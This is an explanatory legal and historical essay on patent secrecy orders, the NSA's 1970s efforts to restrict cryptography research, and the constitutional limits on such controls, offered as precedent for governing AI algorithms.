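Damage from a secrecy order is very hard to prove. An inventor would normally show what a patent was worth by pointing to sales, licences or offers from investors. Under a strict order, the inventor can't show the invention to customers or investors, so this evidence never exists. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims still required an inventor to prove actual loss, instead of presuming that secrecy had caused some. The government can argue that the invention might have failed commercially anyway, as most patented inventions do.

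Claims for government use avoid part of this problem, because there is a real product or programme to value. But the inventor has to find out that the government is using the invention, and that information may also be classified.

For newer applications, patent law offers some compensation in time instead of money, adding a day to the patent's term for each day that a secrecy order delayed the patent. This protects the full length of the monopoly, but it's worth little if competitors have moved on to better technology by the time the patent issues. Many formerly secret applications may never become patents. The patent office rescinded 36 orders in fiscal 2015 and issued only three patents that year on applications that had once been secret.

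The best documented recent claim came from Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, whose invention had both military and civilian uses in aircraft. *The Patent That Disappeared* (2026), a self-published account from Breaking Silence Press that is highly critical of the government, dates their secrecy order to 22 January 2009. They sued the Air Force in May 2014. The judge dismissed part of their case in September 2015, and the government settled for $63,000 that December, according to documents collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

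By then almost seven years had passed since the order. Outsiders don't know what the invention was worth, so they can't tell whether $63,000 was generous or far too little. The case settled before the court decided how to value a secret invention, so it gives later inventors little guidance.

### Secrecy for economic reasons

In April 2012 the Patent Office asked the public whether it should also keep inventions secret to protect the country's "economic security". The Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for "Economic Security"* reports that Congress directed the request, and that some members worried about foreign competitors exploiting new American inventions. Because the office usually publishes applications after 18 months, a foreign company can often read about an invention before the inventor has a patent to enforce.

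A secrecy order is a harsh way to keep an invention secret, because the inventor goes without a patent while the order lasts and may be unable to sell the invention or raise money. Inventors who don't plan to apply abroad can instead ask the patent office not to publish their applications until it grants the patent.

An economic test would also have covered far more inventions, because almost any commercially valuable invention could help a foreign company, while relatively few patent applications could help a foreign army. Officials would have had to decide which inventions were important enough to keep secret, and the most valuable ones, which were the most likely to qualify, would also have been the most expensive to suppress.

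The inquiry did not change the law. Section 181 still refers only to national security, and the Patent Office's manual contains no economic test. But the statute does not define "national security", and officials have since linked it to economic security. *US patent head defends examiner 'national security' designation* (Robertson, 2025) reports that Martin-Wallace, defending Trump's order on collective bargaining in November 2025, told the court that patent examiners do national security work because patents contribute to the country's economic security. She was arguing about labour law, not secrecy orders, and *National Weather Service Employees Organization v. Trump* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) records that the judge paused the case in December 2025 before ruling on the unions' request for an injunction. If a defence agency applied the same reasoning to section 181, it could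 seek a secrecy order on an invention with no military use, without Congress adding an economic test.

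## What happened when officials tried to control cryptography research?

Cryptography, the study of codes, is the closest precedent for controlling AI algorithms. By the 1970s, researchers in universities and companies were inventing mathematical codes that a programmer who understood them could run on an ordinary computer. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, had faced little competition in the field.

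In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key that anyone can use to lock a message and a private key that unlocks it, so strangers can write to each other secretly without first exchanging a key. The NSA feared that open research on such methods would help foreign governments adopt codes the agency could not break, and might reveal the principles behind American codes.

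In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a practical version of public-key cryptography, now called RSA. It relies on a computer being able to multiply two large prime numbers easily, while factoring, or recovering the primes from their product, is extremely hard. According to a declassified NSA history, cryptologists working in secret had discovered the technique five years earlier, and the agency still considered it secret. If RSA had been a nuclear weapon design, the MIT team's version would have been born secret, but no such law covered codes.

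### The 1977 warning letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium on related research. Meyer claimed that articles on cryptography fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the weapons export rules, which also cover cryptographic devices and technical information about them. He suggested that the IEEE and its authors could face prosecution. He did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but *Science* magazine found out.

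Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounted in Stanford University's magazine that Hellman had already asked the NSA which subjects he should avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He now asked the university's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could publish. Schwartz thought he could, but warned that if a court disagreed, Stanford could not pay the fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students present their own papers, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. On 10 October 1977 the students stood on stage while Hellman presented their work, and the symposium passed without incident.

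The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later concluded that Meyer wrote the letter on his own initiative. The NSA history says the same, but adds that he had been promoting the same legal theory inside the agency, where officials were considering it as one of several ways to stop cryptography from "going public".

The export rules were unclear enough to make the threat plausible. They exempted published information, but a footnote made authors responsible for getting any government approval they needed before publishing. In February 1980 the State Department announced that nobody needed approval to publish in the United States. Researchers still needed it to disclose certain technical data, including algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", to foreign nationals. A professor could publish a method in a journal with foreign subscribers but might need permission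 to explain it to a foreign visitor. The Justice Department had privately advised in 1978 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on private cryptographic ideas.

### Two secrecy orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. He had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research. A university foundation applied for a patent on the device in October 1977, and on 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested.

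Davida told a House subcommittee that he first heard about the order in a phone call, which several students overheard while waiting to see him. He had described the device in a technical report, which the department's secretary might have sent to anyone who asked. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked his own work.

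The university's chancellor asked the NSF for help, newspapers reported the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Bobby Inman, a navy admiral who had become NSA director in July 1977, called it a bureaucratic error. A middle manager had requested the order even though the material had already appeared in print, and the agency had no system for senior staff to challenge such decisions. Inman also pointed out that if Davida had chosen to publish in academic journals, the question of a secrecy order would not have arisen.

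Around the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, invented by Carl Nicolai and his colleagues. Inman defended the order, saying that senior staff had disagreed about whether the device was a threat and that when in doubt the agency should "err on the side of national security". Judge Warren reasoned in much the same way in the *Progressive* case the next year.

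Nicolai told the press that the order was part of a plan to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978 and granted the patent in February 1980. The House Committee on Government Operations recorded no official reason for the reversal, which followed Nicolai's public complaints. Inman said the dispute had probably helped to sell the scrambler, because customers could see the attempt to suppress it as a reason to buy it.

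The NSA then required a board of senior employees to approve every request for a secrecy order. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. The government's most important codes had never depended on these orders. In 1937, for instance, army officials decided two inventions by the cryptologist William Friedman were too sensitive to put in a patent application.

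### Research grants

The NSA also tried to influence research before researchers had anything to publish or patent. In June 1975 an NSF grant holder who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while he checked. Six days later the NSF's lawyers replied that they could find no such law, and that the NSA's legal office did not know of one either.

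In April 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency "control" over all cryptographic work. He told them that the NSF's lawyers had found no directive covering research. Later in the meeting the officials said they would have to get a law passed. The NSF agreed to send the NSA relevant grant proposals for technical comment, but Weingarten refused to accept secret objections. Three weeks later one of the visitors, Cecil Corry, wrote to thank the NSF for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division concerned, told his superiors that he had not agreed to do so.

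Even when the NSA saw grant proposals in advance, it could miss the important ones. It had reviewed the application for the grant that led to RSA and returned it without comment. According to the NSA history, the wording was so general that the reviewers did not spot the threat. They could hardly have done better, since researchers usually apply for a grant before they make the discovery.

In September 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA start its own small programme of unclassified university research. He thought this would prevent further disputes, but it led to another in August 1980, when the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal because of an "interagency matter". Inman telephoned the next day to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would try to classify his results and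 cut off his funding if he objected.

Adleman's research concerned what makes a calculation easy or hard, a basic question in computer science. Rivest complained that officials were moving the line between cryptography and other subjects in a way that threatened ordinary research. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Adleman eventually got his NSF grant.

Two years earlier, the Senate intelligence committee had cleared the NSA of pressing the NSF to block grants, but found that vague federal rules were creating uncertainty that harmed creative research. The Adleman case is the clearest evidence that a researcher could lose NSF money because of the NSA's interest, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the proposal, although the NSA was offering to replace the money rather than stop the work.

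### A born-secret law for codes

In an interview that *Science* published in October 1978, Inman indicated that the NSA would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act. His staff had already drafted a bill. According to the NSA history, a committee of senior employees had given him three options over the previous autumn and winter: do nothing, seek new legislation, or ask companies and academics to cooperate voluntarily. Those who favoured doing nothing argued that a public debate would alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their codes and prompt them to buy better ones.

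Inman first sought legislation. Daniel Silver, the NSA's chief lawyer, circulated a draft Cryptologic Information Protection Act. It would have created a United States Cryptologic Board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years. Violators could have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The draft was milder than the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed indefinite secrecy and life sentences. It also seems to have relied on the board to decide what to restrict, instead of making a whole subject secret from birth. In that respect it resembled a patent secrecy order that officials could issue without waiting for a patent application.

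The bill had almost no chance of passing, and the agency's historian found no evidence that anyone seriously considered it. Congress and President Jimmy Carter's White House wanted to free American business from Pentagon restrictions. In November 1977 Carter had given the Commerce Department responsibility for helping the private sector protect unclassified information, such as data on currency exchange, so the NSA faced a rival department with its own interest in civilian codes. Hellman doubted that a law would have worked, because researchers give so many talks about their work before submitting it for publication.

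Inman kept arguing for more power. In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, he said that uncontrolled publication of cryptologic information posed serious dangers. But he proposed that any new restrictions within the United States apply only to a "central core" of critical information, and that the government have to prove the need for secrecy and get a court's approval. He also proposed prompt compensation for anyone who lost money as a result.

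H.R. 7331, a House bill introduced in May 1980, came much closer to the born-secret model. It would have let the Secretary of Defense list kinds of information about military equipment, including cryptographic devices. Publishing information of those kinds would have been illegal unless the Secretary decided that secrecy was against the national interest. A new idea could therefore have been illegal to publish before any official had seen it. The House committee called the bill the most drastic proposal on cryptology in that Congress. By September, none of the three departments Congress had consulted had commented on it, and it did not become law.

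### Voluntary review

The NSA had sometimes persuaded authors to withhold their work, though it had no legal power to make them. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee that this had happened to three articles in the journal's first three years. One was his own 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers had solved Germany's Enigma machine before the Second World War. He sent it to the NSA for comment, and about three months later an official asked him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to comply, but he wanted "a decent reason".

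Inman wanted a more formal arrangement. On a visit to the University of California, Berkeley, he argued fruitlessly with hostile professors for an hour. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman was telling the truth about the danger. The discussion became more practical and led the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The NSF paid for it. The members included Davida, representatives of several scientific societies, and the NSA's general counsel.

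When the group met in 1980, the NSA's lawyer asked the others to accept, for the time being, that open cryptography research could sometimes endanger national security. They would have to take this on faith because the evidence was secret. In May they voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without deciding whether it would be desirable. The NSA had known for two years about the Justice Department's 1978 opinion on the constitutional problems, but had not given it to the public members.

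In 1981, the group adopted a scheme that let researchers choose to send their papers to the NSA before publication. Under a draft from the previous autumn, if a researcher and the NSA disagreed, a committee of five people with security clearances would read the paper and advise the NSA's director whether the government should try to stop its publication. The director would appoint two of them, and the president's science adviser would appoint the other three from outside the government.

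Davida opposed any controls on academics. Hellman, whose papers had helped start the dispute, voted for the scheme. According to the NSA history, Inman had privately persuaded him that the agency had a legitimate interest in research like his.

The NSA's historian gave no figure for how many papers went through review, but wrote that the reviewers requested very few changes and that authors could make most of them easily. The agency once helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, who thanked it. The review scheme clearly did little damage to open research, but it is much harder to tell whether it protected any secrets, because an author who expected a serious objection could publish without submitting the paper.

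The reviews continued for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied so quickly.

### The House committee's recommendations

The House Committee on Government Operations published its report in December 1980, while the study group was still working. It found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified. However, it warned that they could acquire that status through regulations or agreements if Congress did not get involved. It made recommendations to several parts of the government:

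- The president should report to the committee on the administration's discussions before adopting a policy on public cryptography.
- The Justice Department should examine whether prepublication review was within the NSA's mandate and consistent with the First Amendment.
- The State Department should rewrite the arms export rules to meet the constitutional objections.
- The NSF should reject any attempt by the NSA to involve itself in cryptography grants on national security grounds, but should again encourage it to fund a small unclassified programme of its own.
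- The NSA should stop asking authors not to publish without telling them why, and its director should personally decide whether to request each secrecy order.

The committee was also uneasy about a voluntary system. It thought any agreement had to protect researchers' constitutional rights, and that self-regulation with weaker protections "would be no deal at all".

### Comparison with AI algorithms

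Officials trying to control AI algorithms would have trouble defining which research to cover. Davida testified that theory and application often differ little in computer science, because a programmer can quickly turn an abstract procedure into a working machine. A better way to train AI might likewise begin as a general result about optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem. A definition broad enough to include that result would also cover researchers who had no interest in AI.

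In some ways, though, an AI training method would be easier to keep secret than a code. Hellman and his colleagues wanted to protect communication between strangers, who have to use compatible methods. An AI company can use its training method privately and sell access to the finished model, so it already has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, as the owners of the SILEX enrichment process did. A rival might also lack the chips to use the method, whereas a new code could run on a cheap microprocessor.

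Officials would know less about AI than the NSA knew about codes. Inman testified in 1980 that the government had already examined every cryptographic idea that outsiders had produced, usually years earlier. Private companies do much of the leading AI research, so the government might depend on them to explain which discoveries mattered. It would also have less financial influence over them than it had over professors who needed federal grants.

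The harm from publishing an AI discovery would also be harder to predict. The NSA at least knew that it could lose the ability to read particular foreign messages. Even so, Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the new codes had spread more slowly than he expected and had done less damage to intelligence gathering than he feared. Looking back, he said he would have been more interested in how quickly the researchers could make codes available to protect American companies and the government. A cheaper way to train AI could help a weapons programme, a hospital and a software company, and officials would have to weigh all these uses before they knew how well the method worked.

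## Are these powers constitutional?

No appeals court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, because the *Progressive* appeal ended without a ruling. As far as public records show, no court has decided whether a patent secrecy order violates the First Amendment. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, searched two legal databases and found only two lawsuits that raised the question. In one, the plaintiff never identified a secrecy order. The plaintiffs in the other, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles.

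In *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Dept. of Air Force* (2015), the Damnjanovics argued that the Invention Secrecy Act was unconstitutional because it stopped them from describing their invention to anyone, including potential customers. The argument failed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan because the secrecy order was no longer in force. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the judge regarded the harms as "past injuries", so the couple lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to bring a case.

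An inventor whose secrecy order is still in force has standing to challenge it, but explaining the invention in open court could be a crime. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold sensitive evidence and sometimes have a case dismissed. By the time an inventor can speak safely, it is usually too late to challenge the order.

It may be possible to overcome these obstacles. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court allowed a secret trial of an inventor's compensation claim, provided there was no serious risk of revealing military secrets. A judge could hear a First Amendment claim in the same way. Nestor recommends better procedures for such hearings and a rule that preserves an inventor's standing to sue after the secrecy order ends.

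Few people can sue, because the Patent Office issued an average of 15 secrecy orders a year on private inventions from 2020 to 2024. In *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007*, Aftergood (2007) called secrecy orders a "constitutional anomaly" that nobody had successfully challenged. The Invention Secrecy Act's survival since 1951 is therefore weak evidence that it is constitutional.

### The legal tests

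Stopping a publication and punishing its author afterwards raise different constitutional questions. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White voted to let the newspapers publish, but wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding convictions on facts that would not justify stopping publication. Whether the government must pay for an idea it keeps secret is a third question, under the Fifth Amendment.

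*Near v. Minnesota* set the main rule against the government stopping publication, but left room for exceptions such as the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. An enemy could use a sailing date to sink a ship within days, and the date would be useless once the ship arrived. A weapon design can stay dangerous for decades, but a foreign government would usually need years to turn it into a weapon.

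In the Pentagon Papers case, the Court held only, in a short unsigned opinion, that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint. Lawyers usually quote the test in Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which White joined. Stewart would have allowed an injunction only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice William Brennan's test was at least as strict, and Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas opposed all such injunctions, so five of the nine justices would have required at least what Stewart did.

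For other restrictions on speech, courts ask whether the law depends on what people say. If it does, they normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. If the law targets something else, such as the noise from a loudspeaker, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that requires the law to serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

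The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, and a secrecy order depends on what a patent application would reveal, so both appear to call for strict scrutiny. The government could argue for a less demanding test by saying that it regulates what people can do with technical information rather than the ideas the information expresses.

### Stopping a nuclear publication

The government's best argument is that information about nuclear weapons is the kind of exception the justices had in mind. In the Pentagon Papers case, Brennan suggested that the government might suppress information even in peacetime if it would set off a nuclear holocaust. As Warren stressed, a court can't undo a publication it wrongly allowed. The government can also argue that the Act covers one narrow subject and requires it to persuade a judge before getting an injunction.

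Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University, answered these arguments in a 1980 article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted. She concluded that if the Act covered private information, it almost certainly violated the First Amendment.

Cheh objected to Warren's method of weighing nuclear war against the public's need for particular technical details. That comparison will nearly always favor censorship, because no single detail is worth a war. She thought the Pentagon Papers test existed to prevent this kind of balancing by requiring clear proof that publication would directly cause serious harm. She would have asked whether the information was already public, whether others could easily work it out, and whether having it was close to having a bomb. She noted that experts saw the main obstacles to building a bomb as obtaining skilled staff, expensive plants,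 and plutonium or enriched uranium.

A defender of the Act could reply that this test works badly for unlikely disasters. If publishing a design had a 1% chance of eventually leading to five million deaths, the expected loss would be 50,000 lives, yet the government could not show that harm would "surely" follow. But officials could use the same arithmetic to suppress a great deal of research in biology, chemistry and computing, and they would estimate the probabilities themselves.

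Cheh's point about practical obstacles also depends on the kind of information. A country that learns the principles of a hydrogen bomb still has to obtain the fuel, but a much cheaper way to enrich uranium would help it do that.

She objected mainly that the Act is overbroad. Its definition of Restricted Data is wide enough to include evidence that a reactor is unsafe, a discovery that would make it safer, or a study of cancer among nuclear workers. Defenders can answer that officials have declassified most information about civilian reactors and have sued publishers only in 1979. But people may still keep quiet rather than risk prosecution under an overbroad law.

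Cheh relied on *United States v. Robel* (1967), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred members of certain communist organisations from working in defence plants. The Court accepted that Congress could guard against sabotage but said it had to use a narrower law. But in 1973 the Court said that courts should strike down a law entirely for overbreadth only if the overbreadth is substantial compared with the law's legitimate uses. The Atomic Energy Act has clear legitimate uses against spies and leakers, so a court would be more likely to forbid particular uses of it than to strike down the whole Act.

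A court could also avoid the constitutional question by ruling that Congress never clearly authorised control of private work, the issue on which government lawyers disagreed in 1965. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court refused to assume that Congress had authorised a constitutionally doubtful security programme when Congress had not said so explicitly.

### Fair notice and public facts

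The Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires criminal laws to give people fair warning of what they forbid. Congress discussed this problem when it rewrote the Act in 1954. Representative Carl Durham asked a witness, the New York lawyer Oscar Ruebhausen, whether a physicist who had never seen a classified document could write a newspaper article that officials would regard as secret. Ruebhausen said he was troubled that the bill had no exception for "the wholly innocent communication".

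The committee briefly adopted a version under which information became secret only after the Atomic Energy Commission classified it. J. Lee Rankin of the Justice Department then warned that prosecutors would have to prove that officials had classified the information properly, which might mean revealing secret classification guides. Apparently for that reason, the committee restored the automatic rule, which made spies easier to prosecute but gave everyone else less warning about what was secret.

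In response to a vagueness challenge, the government can cite *Gorin v. United States* (1941), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the Espionage Act was too vague. The Court reasoned that prosecutors had to prove the defendant intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would. Section 224(b) of the Atomic Energy Act uses similar words. This requirement protects honest people reasonably well in a spying case, because a spy usually knows that the information is secret. But an independent physicist may not know whether her article contains anything secret, even if she knows that foreign governments will read it.

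Inventors have a similar problem because the current list of technologies that can lead to a secrecy order is secret. Nestor compared the heavily redacted American list from 2009 with a 2008 list that the British government released with few deletions. The British list suggests that officials could give inventors more warning without revealing much.

James Goodale, then in a senior position at the New York Times Company, objected in a 1979 column on the *Progressive* case to censoring conclusions that people drew from public facts. Every invention combines existing facts, he argued. On the government's theory, officials could have stopped John Aristotle Phillips from publishing his Princeton undergraduate paper on how to make an atomic bomb. The government answered that a combination of harmless facts could itself be dangerous. Some combinations are dangerous, but the government must still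 prove that a particular one will cause direct and immediate harm.

Even so, Goodale suggested that the magazine might be wiser not to seek a final decision. He thought courts were becoming less protective of the press and feared that an article about the hydrogen bomb would lead them to accept the born-classified theory.

The Act protects authors by requiring a court hearing, but secret evidence weakens that protection. A lawyer with a security clearance can argue in a closed courtroom but may be unable to ask the author how to answer the government's experts. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court avoided a similar problem by not relying on the classified evidence the government had filed. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this and wrote that secret evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns. A judge could not easily avoid secret evidence in a nuclear case, because the article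 in dispute might itself be secret.

### The patent applicant's choice

The Invention Secrecy Act allows patent secrecy orders without a court hearing and without the agency ever proving that the speech is unprotected. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films, the Supreme Court held that a censor must promptly allow the speech or go to court, and must prove that the speech is unprotected.

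The government would answer that nobody has to apply for a patent, and that an inventor who cares more about speaking can publish instead. American law allows an inventor to publish first and apply within a year, although the inventor may then lose patent rights in countries with stricter rules.

This would be a strong argument if the government only withheld the patent, but a secrecy order also forbids the inventor to describe the invention to people she could lawfully have told the day before she applied. In a 2013 case about grants to groups fighting AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government could control how recipients used its money but not what they said outside the programme. By that reasoning, the ban on speech would be harder to defend than the refusal to issue a patent.

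Nestor concludes that the Act as a whole may be constitutional, because some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a prior restraint. But she also concludes that individual inventors could have strong cases. She cites *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), in which an inventor sued because officials refused to impose a secrecy order on his method of enriching uranium. The judge ruled that the danger of someone using the application for a nuclear attack was "too remote and generalized" to give the inventor standing.

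The judge made this statement while deciding whether one man's fears entitled him to sue, and did not consider what an agency might be able to prove about a particular invention. Nestor therefore goes too far in thinking that the statement casts doubt on all secrecy orders.

### Export licences and source code

The Justice Department's own lawyers have doubted that the government can require licences for private technical speech. In 1978, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* found that the arms export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas, partly because they lacked meaningful safeguards. Ten months later, the department sued *The Progressive*. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because export officials could refuse a licence without going to court, while the Atomic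 Energy Act required the government to get an injunction from a judge.

In 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel distinguished between helping a foreign company and sharing information. It relied on *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a case about an American company that gave French firms technical help with missile parts. The office thought the government could require a licence for such help, but generally could not require one from a university lecturer, or from an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home, just because a listener might take the information abroad and use it to make weapons. It left open an exception for special circumstances, such as a grave and immediate threat to national security.

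The State Department revised the rules, but the Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) still found serious constitutional problems in them. The office could not imagine circumstances in which the government could constitutionally restrict the export of information that was already public, even if one agency had released it without another's permission. In the *Progressive* case, by contrast, the government had argued that the contents of two weapons reports had not become public when officials released them by accident.

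In the 1990s the government tried to distinguish software from speech. When an engineer named Philip Karn wanted to export a disk of encryption programs, the State Department told him the disk needed a licence because of what the software could do, regardless of any information it contained. The department let people freely export a book that contained the same programs in print.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the rules because he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. She held that the licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint but rejected his overbreadth claim and most of his vagueness claims.

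A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with Bernstein in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules, which the Commerce Department had taken over by then, burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. But her opinion is not settled law, because the court withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

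The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny to regulation of code, because code can make a computer do something. The court did not decide whether the licensing requirement was constitutional, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the relaxed rules.

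In 2001 another appeals court applied that lower standard in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* and upheld an injunction against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that code was speech but said that the law targeted what the program did.

The government's argument about function is strongest for a program that anyone can run, and much weaker for an equation or a written explanation, which someone has to understand and apply. A researcher might publish an AI training method in any of these forms.

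Courts can also leave a restriction in place without deciding whether it is constitutional. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused a preliminary injunction to Defense Distributed, a company that wanted to post files for 3D-printing guns. The majority thought the public interest in national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company's speech, and did not decide the First Amendment claim. In *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State*, Scheindlin (2016) likewise refused a Washington law firm's request for a preliminary injunction against parts of the arms export rules.

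In these cases the speakers needed an injunction to escape the licensing rules, whereas in the *Progressive* case the government needed one to stop the magazine. Delay and uncertainty usually hurt the party that has to ask for an injunction, so any law that forbids speech until officials approve it gives those officials an advantage.

### How far judges defer on national security

Two later Supreme Court decisions help the government, though neither involved an American publishing original research. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), Americans wanted to teach designated foreign terrorist groups how to use international law and petition the United Nations, but Congress had made it a crime to give such groups training or expert advice. The Court applied a demanding test because whether the law applied depended on what the speakers taught, but it upheld the law 6–3. The Court gave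 considerable weight to the government's view that even peaceful help could support terrorism, without requiring detailed proof.

However, the law applied only to speech coordinated with a terrorist group or provided to it. The Court said explicitly that it was not suggesting Congress could ban independent speech, even if that speech benefited terrorists. A researcher who publishes a paper for everyone resembles an independent speaker more than someone who trains a terrorist group, even if a hostile government reads the paper.

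In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The Court accepted the government's prediction that China could use the app to collect data on about 170 million Americans. But it assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about data did not depend on what people said on the app. The born-secret rule, by contrast, restricts speech because of its content.

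Cheh admitted that courts might be poorly equipped to assess threats to national security, but she still thought they should do it, because officials tend to see such threats in a very wide range of activities. Judges today might trust officials' predictions more than she wanted, but neither decision abolished the special rule against prior restraint.

### Punishing publication afterwards

A prosecution gives the author more protection than an injunction, because a jury must decide whether the author broke the law. The author can also argue that the law is unconstitutional, a defence usually unavailable to someone who disobeys an injunction, even if a higher court would have overturned it. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel wrote that a criminal statute "chills" speech, while a prior restraint, such as an injunction against publishing, "freezes" it.

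Before reaching the First Amendment, a court would have to decide whether section 224's ban on communicating Restricted Data covers publication. Goodale argued that it does not, noting that in the Pentagon Papers case a trial judge and Justice Douglas had read similar words in the Espionage Act to exclude publication. Cheh found this less convincing because the Atomic Energy Act, unlike the Espionage Act, has no separate provisions on publishing, and because witnesses and members of Congress had used "communicate" and "publish" interchangeably. She thought Congress probably meant to include publication but had not considered that the government might use the Act to stop a newspaper before it published.

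Under the usual First Amendment test, the government can punish speech that might lead to crime only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Cheh pointed out that a technical article does not urge anyone to do anything. If the government could punish authors simply for making harm easier, the same rule might cover the formula for nerve gas or instructions for making petrol bombs.

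Courts have sometimes upheld punishment for technical instruction when the link to violence was close. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of the leaders of an armed group who had taught members to make explosives when the group was ready to attack transport and communications at a moment's notice. A 1999 federal law similarly makes it a crime to teach bomb-making, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows the recipient intends to use it that way.

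The government would therefore have a strong case under section 224(a) against someone who gave a hostile state a bomb design in order to help it. Section 224(b) is more doubtful when the government uses it against an independent researcher who publishes openly, because "reason to believe" requires neither a harmful purpose nor a known recipient. No court has decided after a trial whether the government can use section 224(b) this way.

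### Taking property without payment

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. An unpublished idea can be property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection covers a company's trade secrets about pesticides. But it also held that the government could use or disclose data the company had submitted in exchange for permission to sell its products, if the company had known the conditions in advance. The government could make a similar argument about people who choose to apply for patents, but that argument would be weaker if the inventor could not have known that the invention was on a secret list.

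The Invention Secrecy Act provides for compensation, so the dispute is mainly about whether inventors can get it. The House Committee on Government Operations called this right "more illusory than real" after finding that agencies had denied 10 of the 29 claims since 1945. Defence agencies also argued that an inventor suffered no damage if the government was the only possible buyer and chose not to buy, which would let an agency suppress a weapon design without owing the inventor anything.

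More than thirty years after *Constant*, Wheeler (2012), in *Linick v. USA*, still treated proof that the secrecy order had caused actual damage as central to a compensation claim. The Damnjanovics argued that the Act had deprived them of property without due process or just compensation, but they settled for $63,000, which left the constitutional question open.

The Atomic Energy Act gives no general right to compensation for private information that becomes Restricted Data. People who make certain inventions useful only for nuclear weapons can't patent them. The Act lets these inventors apply for an award, but does not require the government to grant one. Franklin Parks, the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer, concluded in 1965 that the government would owe nothing for restricting private data. But a company that lost all the value of its research would have a stronger claim than one that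 could still use the research under security rules, as the owners of SILEX do.

Compensation for lost income would not settle the free speech question, because the First Amendment protects speech whether or not it earns money. Howard Morland's article was probably worth little more than a freelance fee, so the government could have compensated him in full and still kept readers from seeing the article.

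## Did secrecy keep the ideas from spreading, and what did it cost?

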